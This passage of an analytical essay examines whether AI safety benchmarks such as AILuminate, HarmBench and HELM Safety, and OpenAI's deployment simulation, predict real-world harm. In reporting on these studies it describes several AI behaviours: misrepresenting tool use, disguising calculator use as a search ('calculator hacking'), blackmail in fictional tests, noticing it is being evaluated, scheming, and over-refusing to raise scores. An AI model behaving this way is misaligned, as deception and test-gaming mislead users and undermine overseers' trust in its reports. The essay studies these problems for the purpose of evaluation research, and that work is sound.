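A buyer might accept all these limits if chatbots with better grades turned out to cause less harm. No published document appears to compare the grades with incidents or with production rates, meaning how often a model shows a given behavior in real use. Ghosh and colleagues write that their list of hazards "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm." CVSS's maintainers similarly say that their score measures severity, not risk.

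The AILuminate paper lists many ways a benchmark can mislead people, with possible remedies. MLCommons marked two of the most relevant remedies as not adopted: taking prompts from chatbots in real use, and comparing the test prompts with prompts from such a chatbot and publishing the differences. Instead, fifteen volunteers each judged whether 30 to 50 prompts seemed realistic, and MLCommons compared the length of its prompts with those in a collection of real conversations. These checks can catch absurd prompts, but they mostly establish face validity.

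Ghosh and colleagues say that users' privacy would make it almost impossible to use recorded prompts. Privacy is a serious obstacle for an outside nonprofit but a smaller one for developers, who could count violating answers in their own records and publish only the rates.

MLCommons interprets the grades more cautiously on its page of French results, where it states that the tests "only have negative predictive power," meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness, while a good result shows only that the test found no critical one. This is a sensible way to use the benchmark, but even a bad grade shows only that a chatbot answers invented prompts badly, and how much harm follows is still unknown.

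This caution is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the overall grade, which Ghosh and colleagues want to help nontechnical people answer yes-or-no questions such as "Should I buy this system?" MLCommons tells the same people not to rely on AILuminate alone and to investigate vendors' safety claims themselves, but a busy purchasing manager is more likely to remember the grade than this advice.

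### How MLCommons is making it a standard

AILuminate was called a standard almost from the start. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) quoted a supporter as saying that the launch "sets a critical foundation for AI safety standards." A few months later, Ghosh and colleagues called it the first comprehensive "industry-standard" benchmark for the risk and reliability of AI products. They also called it a first step toward a global standard in the same paper, which was more accurate because the industry had had little time to adopt it.

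AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that at the launch, MLCommons' president, Peter Mattson, compared AI with the car and aviation industries, where measurement and research had made products safer. MLCommons has since cited the New Car Assessment Program as a precedent, on the evidence that five-star cars grew from a negligible share of a large market to more than 86%. This growth shows that carmakers respond to ratings, but the evidence that more stars mean fewer severe injuries comes from studies of real crashes.

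International standards have given the benchmark more official standing. MLCommons says that parts 2 and 3 of ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardized testing. A citation doesn't make a test compulsory, and it isn't evidence that the test predicts harm. MLCommons is also helping to write part 8, on the grounds that "standards are made by those in the room." That part will set out what makes a benchmark good.

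In February 2026 MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, with backing from Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG. The program is to include a testing service for developers, a risk label, and a framework for adapting the tests to other languages and industries. The label matters most here because MLCommons designed it for non-specialists and wants companies to use it in procurement. MLCommons has already invited organizations to refer to its benchmarks and labels when they assess vendors.

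Google and Microsoft also make models that AILuminate grades. MLCommons responds to worries about conflicts of interest by pointing to its open process, its directors' legal duties and its use of several outside prompt suppliers. It also sees little long-term incentive for anyone to cheat. That is hard to accept if the label succeeds, because developers would have an obvious reason to cheat once buyers choose models by their grades. Keeping the prompts and judges secret is better protection against cheating.

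MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reported in May 2026 that 109 models had been benchmarked, counting all the AILuminate tests. Far fewer have public grades under their own names, because the jailbreak results are anonymous. MLCommons had planned to finish the jailbreak test in the first quarter of 2026 but still listed it as a draft in June. In September, the website menu in MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone* had no entry for the assurance program or its label, though this is weak evidence of how far the work has progressed.

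No regulator or major buyer appears to require an AILuminate grade, whereas payment-card companies wrote CVSS into their security rules. Developers can also keep their models out of the results. The French page lists xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA as companies that prohibited testing of a model or asked MLCommons to omit its results.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, which test skills such as programming, but that their reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover safety, fairness and similar concerns, "remains sparse." This suggests that the industry has not yet settled on any safety benchmark as its standard. The finding doesn't directly measure AILuminate's reach, because MLCommons can grade a public chatbot even if its developer reports nothing.

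### BenchRisk and the quality of a benchmark

A strong result in AILuminate's favor is that it ranked first on BenchRisk, which scores benchmarks instead of AI models. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced BenchRisk in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They studied 26 benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes (ways a benchmark could mislead someone who uses it to make a decision) and 196 mitigations (steps that make such failures less likely or less serious).

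BenchRisk treats risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. Experts estimate the severity of each failure on a scale from 0 to 1, and every failure starts with a likelihood of 1. A benchmark earns points for the risk it removes:

$$\text{points} = (\text{severity} \times \text{likelihood})_{\text{before}} - (\text{severity} \times \text{likelihood})_{\text{after}}$$

One failure is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like and adjust a model until it scores well. McGregor and colleagues rated the severity of this failure at 0.8. They estimated that AILuminate makes it 70% less likely by restricting access to its official test. AILuminate gets 0.56 points for lowering the risk from 0.8 to 0.24.

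BenchRisk adds up these points in five areas and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100. AILuminate got 86 for how well users can understand it, 81 for consistency, 77 for correctness, 75 for how long it will stay useful and 51 for how fully it covers its subject. Its average of 74 was the highest, followed by 61 for a set of reasoning puzzles with secret questions.

The result is not independent, because six of BenchRisk's 11 authors also worked on the AILuminate paper. McGregor and colleagues disclose this by marking the benchmarks that share authors with BenchRisk. But the checklist in the AILuminate paper is an early version of BenchRisk's, so AILuminate's makers knew early on what would score well on BenchRisk. The scoring also involves a good deal of judgment. When five of the BenchRisk authors separately scored another benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 mitigations.

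AILuminate may still deserve first place. Most of the other benchmarks come from academics who publish their questions so that others can repeat the work, but this also lets developers train on the questions. AILuminate's secrecy is therefore an advantage for a test meant to guide purchases.

Even a perfect BenchRisk score would not establish that a benchmark has predictive validity. A benchmark scores higher on BenchRisk if it has secret prompts, accurate judges and clear reports, but none of BenchRisk's five areas measures whether models that score better on the benchmark cause less harm.

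BenchRisk's scores also need checking against outcomes, because they are based on expert estimates. McGregor and colleagues made a start by examining whether benchmarks with high scores for staying useful took AI models longer to master. With only seven benchmarks to compare, they rightly drew no firm conclusion.

### Other safety grades

AILuminate's competitors grade different things. RiskRubric, which the Cloud Security Alliance and several partners launched in 2025, gives individual models letter grades for risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades whole companies in its AI Safety Index.

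For the July 2026 edition of the Index, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, including benchmark results, whistleblower protections and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and graded every company in six areas. The institute then averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

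These grades depend heavily on who sits on the panel. But experts can consider things that no set of prompts will reveal, such as whether anyone at a company has the authority to stop a release. They also consider major safety incidents and how companies responded, which would explain part of the correlation between the grades and those incidents. A fair test would use only incidents that happened after the experts gave their grades.

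## HarmBench and HELM Safety: what refusal scores measure

AILuminate keeps its prompts and judges secret, so outsiders can't easily check its grades. HarmBench and HELM Safety, two slightly older sets of tests, are open. Anyone can download their prompts, and HELM Safety also publishes each model's result on each prompt. In 2026 several groups of researchers used open tests like these to find out whether a safety score measures a single attribute, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and whether models keep their rank when the test changes. If a model's rank depends heavily on the choice of judge or prompts, that rank can't be a close guide to how much harm the model will cause.

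### How the two scores work

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text-only. The researchers wanted a common way to compare attacks on a model's safeguards with defenses against them, not a ranking for buyers. Of the text-only requests, 200 are direct, such as one for a program that secretly records someone's typing. Another 100 come with background material, such as a voter's personal details with a request for an email persuading her that a party rigged an election. The last 100 ask for copyrighted text. The researchers wrote the requests by hand, guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies, so the collection doesn't show what real users ask for.

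An AI judge decides whether the model complied with each request. A clear attempt counts as compliance even if the result is useless, so a model that writes a broken keylogger still fails. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its skill, because otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. The rule makes HarmBench a cleaner measure of refusal but weakens its link to harm, because it counts outputs that don't work well enough to hurt anyone.

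*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines HarmBench with four other tests. It launched at Stanford University with results for 24 models.

| Test | Contents |
|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 plainly harmful requests |
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests at launch, 400 by 2026 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 attempts by testers to get harmful answers |
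| XSTest | 450 prompts, some harmful and some that only sound harmful |

HELM Safety scores BBQ against an answer key. For the other four tests, two AI models rate the answers and HELM Safety averages their ratings. The headline metric is the plain average of the five test scores.

An average like this can hide large differences. Suppose one model scores 0.60 on HarmBench and 0.95 on BBQ, and another scores 0.80 and 0.75. If both score 0.93 on the other three tests, both get an overall score of 0.868, although the second refuses more of HarmBench's harmful requests.

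Kaiyom and colleagues state that their tests can't show that a model is safe. They also reran HarmBench on nine models, adding computer-generated text to the prompts to get around the models' safeguards. Scores were 26% lower on average, and some models changed rank. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.90 to 0.60, which put it below GPT-4o mini, which fell from 0.85 to 0.77.

### Tests that nearly every model passes

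Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used HELM Safety's results for 81 models to examine whether any of its tests measures one construct, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the five tests might measure it. But the average pass rate was between 92% and 94% on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, even though the researchers counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect rating.

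These three tests can still identify an unusually weak model, but they do little to distinguish the others from one another, much as five stars from Euro NCAP no longer set a car apart. Harder tests may not replace them soon, because the software behind HELM Safety went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

That left HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67%. Its score could still mix several attributes. A model gets 75% whether it fails only the 100 copyright requests or only 100 requests for weapons and malware.

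### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Pupils who can solve hard sums should almost always solve easy ones. If many pupils solve the hard sums but fail the easy spelling questions, the exam is probably measuring two abilities. Researchers can use the method in the same way to tell whether models fail some prompts because those prompts are harder or because they test something different.

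In a common version of the theory, the chance that a model passes a prompt is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability (in this case, its tendency to refuse), *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates models above that difficulty from those below it. A model whose ability is 1 point above the difficulty passes 73% of the time if *a* is 1, and 95% if *a* is 3. Versions with several dimensions give each model several abilities, such as one for direct requests and another for copyright.

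To compare the versions, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers, fitted each version to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five different splits. They measured the errors by log-loss (lower is better), which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability a version gave to the actual outcome.

| Version | Log-loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|
| One ability, formula above | 0.470 |
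| One ability, with a minimum chance of passing for each prompt | 0.322 |
| Three abilities: direct, with background, copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one for each of HarmBench's topics | 0.255 |

Stewart and colleagues conclude that HarmBench does not measure a single attribute, and three abilities predict clearly better than one. But one ability already predicts a lot. Giving every prompt a 67% chance of a pass would produce a log-loss of about 0.63. With one ability, the log-loss is 0.322, which is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of about 72% each time. With three, it is 0.258, which is equivalent to about 77%.

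Much of the gap seems to come from the copyright requests. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse. When the researchers removed these requests, the simplest one-ability version had a log-loss of 0.293, compared with 0.278 for a version with separate abilities for direct requests and requests with background. The difference is small, and the two abilities had a correlation of 0.785 in the main analysis, so HarmBench without the copyright requests would come fairly close to measuring a single ability.

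The copyright result may also depend on the judges. HarmBench's scoring checks whether the protected text appears in the answer, while HELM Safety uses two AI judges. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat their analysis with HarmBench's scoring.

They also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. Even among models with about the same overall refusal ability, the developer made a difference on 13 of the 398 prompts they analyzed. When they matched models separately on direct requests, requests with background, and copyright requests, only one such prompt remained. Some apparent differences between developers may therefore come from combining different kinds of requests into one score, although the groups are small and real differences could remain.

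### What happens when the judge or the format changes

Khan and Hadfield-Menell varied the judges, which the studies of HELM Safety kept fixed. They tested 13 open models on five other safety benchmarks. Each benchmark had a set of prompts and a scorer, which consisted of an AI judge, its instructions and its threshold for calling an answer unsafe. The researchers scored the answers to every prompt set with every scorer, which gave 25 combinations.

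Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. Unsafe rates vary between scorers partly because the scorers have different thresholds. One counts an answer as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, while another counts any answer that raises an ethical concern.

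The stricter scorer matters to buyers because it changed the models' ranking instead of lowering every score equally. Gemma 2, the safest model on average, always stayed in the top three, and two models altered to stop them refusing stayed near the bottom. Models in the middle moved much more, and the ranking of one specialized in finance spanned nine positions. Buyers are more likely to be choosing between models in the middle than between the best and the worst.

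The researchers then tested whether the benchmarks agree on particular kinds of harm. If "privacy" means the same thing in two benchmarks, their privacy prompts should rank models in similar orders. Those two rankings should also agree more closely than the rankings for privacy and, say, fraud within one benchmark. Otherwise, the rankings depend more on the benchmark than on the kind of harm. Only four of ten categories passed this test: fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm.

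Most of the margins were small, though. Fraud passed with a correlation of 0.84 against 0.81, the other three passed by less than 0.01, and three more categories failed by less than 0.03. The clear failures were privacy (0.29 against 0.69), political campaigning (0.37 against 0.76) and hate, harassment and violence (0.39 against 0.72). People can reasonably disagree about what is unsafe in these areas. For instance, some scorers penalize an explanation of how data breaches expose private information, while others object only to step-by-step instructions.

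Question format also affects safety scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. One set tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted in 42% of multiple-choice answers and 75% of open-ended ones, while GPT-5.2 resisted in 57% and 60%, so which model looks less sycophantic depends on the format. An answer key scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so some of the difference between formats may come from the scoring rather than the models' behavior.

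Gringras also tested models inside scaffolds, software that organizes how a model works on a task. One scaffold split each question into parts, sent them to the model in separate calls, and combined the answers. It lowered the average safety rate by 7.3 percentage points, partly because most of these calls left out the multiple-choice options. On a smaller set of questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of five models and none for the fifth. A company that builds a model into its own software can't assume the published score still applies.

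### How many attributes are there?

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks, including HarmBench. They applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete results, looking for a few underlying attributes that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. One attribute explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%.

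They call the three attributes refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but these names are only labels for groups of benchmarks whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01, while contextual harm was moderately related to it, at 0.65. One of their checks suggested two attributes instead of three, so the number is uncertain.

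Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that sound harmful. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another test of refusals. A developer could therefore raise a model's HarmBench score by making it refuse more requests of every kind. HELM Safety partly guards against this by including harmless prompts from XSTest.

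Fonseca Rivera and colleagues summarize HarmBench with a single ability, while Stewart and colleagues reject a single ability. Different prompts may partly explain the disagreement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only 296 HarmBench prompts, which suggests that they left out the 100 copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues found that one ability does nearly as well as two when those requests are excluded.

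The other apparent conflict is about whether benchmarks rank models alike. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. But *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety benchmarks for the same stated concept often rank models differently. Both findings can be right, because tests may agree when they measure the same behavior but not when they share only a broad label. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested models ranging from small ones to some of the largest. Across such a wide range, two tests can agree strongly overall and still disagree about models that are close together, as in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study.

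All four psychometric studies support reporting separate results instead of one safety score, but none shows that the separate results predict harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen prompts can reproduce a model's HarmBench score fairly accurately, but they note that this does not show that HarmBench predicts safety in real use.

### Safety scores and general ability

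*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow a model's general capability. The researchers gave a set of chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning, then measured how strongly various safety benchmarks correlated with it. MT-Bench, which they counted as a test of alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with the capability score, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 among the capability tests themselves. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher benchmark score as progress on safety, a practice the researchers called safetywashing.

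Later work suggests that the problem depends on the benchmark and even on how it is scored. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests. This affects HELM Safety because BBQ makes up a fifth of its average. BBQ is also often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. HarmBench seems less affected. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between model size and resistance to attacks within model families, except on the copyright requests.

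*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines safety benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The headline metric correlated with general knowledge at 0.76, but the share of safe records that a model correctly recognized correlated with it at only 0.16. The headline metric is also easy to game, because answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

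More capable models weren't always safer, either. In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak information, models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse (the correlation between knowledge and good behavior was −0.44).

A safety score that correlates with capability is not always flawed, because a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But if the safety score predicts incidents no better than a general capability score does, a buyer gains nothing from the safety test.

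### A ceiling on prediction

The more a score depends on which test someone happened to choose, the less it can tell a buyer about later harm. Gringras measured this dependence with a generalizability coefficient, a form of reliability. It estimates how much of the variation in models' average scores comes from differences that would persist if someone chose other benchmarks and scaffolds:

$$G = \frac{\text{variance from lasting differences between models}}{\text{that variance} + \text{variance from the choice of tests and scaffolds}}$$

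*G* would be 1 if models kept the same relative scores whichever tests someone picked, and 0 if their average scores reflected no lasting differences between them. Gringras estimated *G* at 0.251 for the average of four benchmarks, which cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. This implies that lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of tests and scaffolds adds variation of about 4.5 points.

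Low reliability limits how well a score can predict anything. Suppose a score is the sum of a lasting attribute and random error that has nothing to do with the outcome. The error makes the scores vary more without making them any more informative, so the observed correlation shrinks:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Since a true correlation can't exceed 1, the observed one can't exceed the square root of the reliability. For a reliability of 0.251, that ceiling is about 0.50. Even if the lasting attribute completely determined which models cause more harm, the model with the better score would be the safer one in only about two-thirds of pairs, assuming scores and harm follow roughly bell-shaped curves. Errors in measuring the outcome lower the ceiling further. If incident counts had a reliability of 0.5, for example, the ceiling would be about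 0.35.

The figure of 0.50 only illustrates the rule, because the 95% interval around Gringras's estimate runs from 0 to 0.879. At the bottom of that interval the score could predict nothing, and at the top the ceiling would be about 0.94, which would hardly limit prediction. Other analyses of the same experiment gave coefficients of 0.00, 0.37 and 0.58. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a decision to release a model on one composite score. That is reasonable because the score's reliability is unknown, though nobody has shown it to be low.

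The interval is so wide mainly because the calculation used only five models. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with seven. In that group, models that were better at recognizing safe records on R-Judge tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

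Most benchmark studies don't report this kind of uncertainty. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 articles and closely reviewed 445 about benchmarks. Only 16% of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Gringras's coefficient also doesn't measure the reliability of HarmBench, which was not among the four benchmarks. And it counts every disagreement between benchmarks as error, although some of the disagreement may be informative. For example, a model might consistently refuse requests for malware but flatter a user who is having delusions. Its average score would predict neither behavior well, but separate scores for refusal and sycophancy might predict both.

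Using more tests is one way to raise the ceiling. Gringras estimates that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would give a coefficient of 0.51, and so a ceiling of about 0.71. The other way is to predict a particular harm from a narrower score, but narrower scores are based on fewer prompts. HarmBench has only 67 requests about cybercrime, so if a model passes two-thirds of them, its score has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

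## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior, checked against real use

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can take plenty of prompts from its users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used such conversations to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave, then counted how often they did. It also checked how well one of OpenAI's conventional safety tests predicted the same behavior. This is probably the most direct published evidence on whether such a test predicts anything in real use.

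### How deployment simulation works

The researchers start with a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation through that message, delete the current model's reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. If someone spent ten messages on a spreadsheet and then asked for the average of a column, the unreleased model receives all ten messages along with the request and answers it.

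An automated audit first searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior nobody has listed before. An AI grader with fixed instructions then checks each reply for known kinds, such as harassment or false claims to have finished a task. The forecast for each kind is simply the share of replies that the grader flags:

$$\text{forecast rate} = \frac{\text{new model's replies flagged}}{\text{all replies simulated}}$$

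If the grader flags 30 of 200,000 replies for harassment, the forecast is 15 per 100,000. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the model's real replies to get its production rate.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviors, including 11 kinds of disallowed content. Most of the others were kinds of deception. The team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before any member saw the outcomes, but the forecasts for the other two releases were retrospective.

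### How well the conventional test predicted

The conventional test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models tended to give bad answers. A new model's score is the share of its answers that are acceptable. OpenAI publishes the scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. It also uses them in launch decisions, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

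Models fail much more often on very hard test prompts than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of the harassment prompts, but estimates that only about 0.056% of its replies in ordinary use would break the harassment policy. The card warns readers about this difference. A very hard test could still show whether a new model will behave better or worse than the last one, which is what a release team wants to know.

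Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine kinds of disallowed content in each of three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 cases, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 of these, and simulation in 12. In the other 14 cases, where the rate changed less, Challenging Prompts was right 9 times and simulation 8.

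The gap between 7 and 12 correct predictions depends heavily on extremism, which accounts for three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts. No model had failed a single extremism prompt, so the score predicted no change each time. Without extremism, Challenging Prompts was right in 7 of 10 cases and simulation in 9 of 10, and they disagreed only about violent wrongdoing, in two releases. Coin flips would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time. These cases therefore provide little evidence that Challenging Prompts works, though they don't show that it is useless.

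The extremism cases are still evidence against the test. Extremist content in production rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4, and a test that every model passes can't show such a rise. HELM Safety's easier tests have the same weakness.

The researchers also turned the Challenging Prompts scores into forecasts of GPT-5.4's production rates. For each kind of content, they fitted a line to the results of three earlier models:

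$$\log(\text{production rate}) = \alpha \log(\text{failure rate on the test}) + \beta$$

Three points are very few for fitting a line, so some of the errors may come from the conversion rather than the test. Some errors were large. GPT-5.4's failure rate on nonviolent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. By the paper's category figures, the nine converted forecasts did worse overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

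Simulation was more accurate than Challenging Prompts for six of the nine kinds of content. The researchers had registered in advance the hypothesis that it would be better, and the final test gives a p-value of 0.0469, meaning that an advantage this large would arise about 5% of the time if neither method were better. They caution that this result is not confirmatory, because its history is complicated:

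| Forecasts used | When | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Registered March 6, before release | 0.135 |
| From an improved simulation | Registered April 20, after release but before the team saw outcomes | 0.0059 |
| With errors corrected | After the team saw outcomes | 0.0469 |

The last correction fixed a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. The researchers deserve credit for reporting all three results, since many would have published only the second. Simulation probably forecasts better, but the evidence covers only nine categories and one release, and its forecasts made before that release were not clearly more accurate.

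### Why a correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks

Across all 60 pairs of forecast and outcome (20 behaviors in three releases), the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. For GPT-5.4, however, simulation did not beat the naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66).

Both results can be true because some behaviors are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in about 5. Anyone who knows roughly which behaviors are common will make forecasts that correlate highly with the actual rates. Similarly, someone who uses today's temperatures in 20 cities as tomorrow's forecast will correctly predict that Cairo is hotter than Oslo, but can't tell whether either city will warm up. The paper's category figures for GPT-5.4 give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88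 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

Comparing the changes that simulation predicted with the changes that happened is more informative. When both are measured from GPT-5.2's production rates, their correlation across the 20 behaviors is only about 0.39. Without calculator hacking, the least accurate prediction, it is about 0.73. Both figures are probably a little too high, because any chance error in GPT-5.2's rate affects the predicted and actual changes in the same way.

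| Behavior (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation did best at forecasting lies about tools, which include misstating or inventing tool results. It correctly predicted that their rate would triple, an increase the naive forecast would have missed entirely. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose by a fifth.

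The registered scoring rule made that second miss very costly. For a forecast rate *p* and an observed rate *q*, the penalty is

$$-\left[q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

This rule penalizes underestimating a behavior by half about 100 times as heavily when the behavior occurs in 300 of every 100,000 replies as when it occurs in 3. Simulation would have beaten the naive forecast overall if fabricated facts were excluded. The researchers also corrected GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had first entered as 74 instead of 267.7, making simulation look more accurate than it was.

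A rule that weights common behaviors so heavily may not suit a safety team, which might care more about a rare behavior that grows tenfold. In proportional terms, simulation was closer than the naive forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A forecast of no change is hard to beat when rates change little, but a release team doesn't know in advance which behaviors will change. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reported that simulation was right 92% of the time, against 54% for standard tests, but left out simulation's failure to beat the naive forecast.

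### The miss on calculator hacking

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the method, so a typical forecast for a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 6.7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI predicted from simulation that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

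To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again, this time in simulation. The model and the users' requests were the same, so any difference in the rate of misbehavior had to come from the simulated setting, for example from tools that work differently there. Most of the largest errors came from the setting. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect setting, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

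That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask next year. But it is a projection that only forecasts for later models can confirm. A simulation of a single moment would also miss some changes over time. Misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to its models' hidden instructions may explain part of the weekly variation.

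Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence that the audit can find new problems. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by running the audit on a simulation of that release. But this is a single, fairly common behavior that they already knew about. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. The researchers conclude that no new misbehavior occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in their sample of about 700,000 conversations.

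### Tests that look like tests

Safety tests may also predict poorly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being in an alignment test and, separately, for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

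| Source of conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions being in an alignment test | Reasons about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Tests for scheming check whether a model covertly pursues its own goals, and tests for reward hacking check whether it cheats to get a better score.

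On all three measures, the simulation resembles real use far more closely than the tests do. The first column is less alarming than it looks, because the classifier relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, and recognizing a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted. The 26.8% comes almost entirely from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 44%. In 8 of the 15 scheming tests, the model never mentioned being tested.

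These rates don't show how much a model's behavior would change if it believed a test was real. The rates probably don't explain the poor forecasts from Challenging Prompts, since those prompts come from real conversations. A likelier reason is that OpenAI chose the prompts from older models' failures. Such a collection shows whether a new model has fixed those failures, but it can miss new ones.

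### What outsiders can do with public conversations

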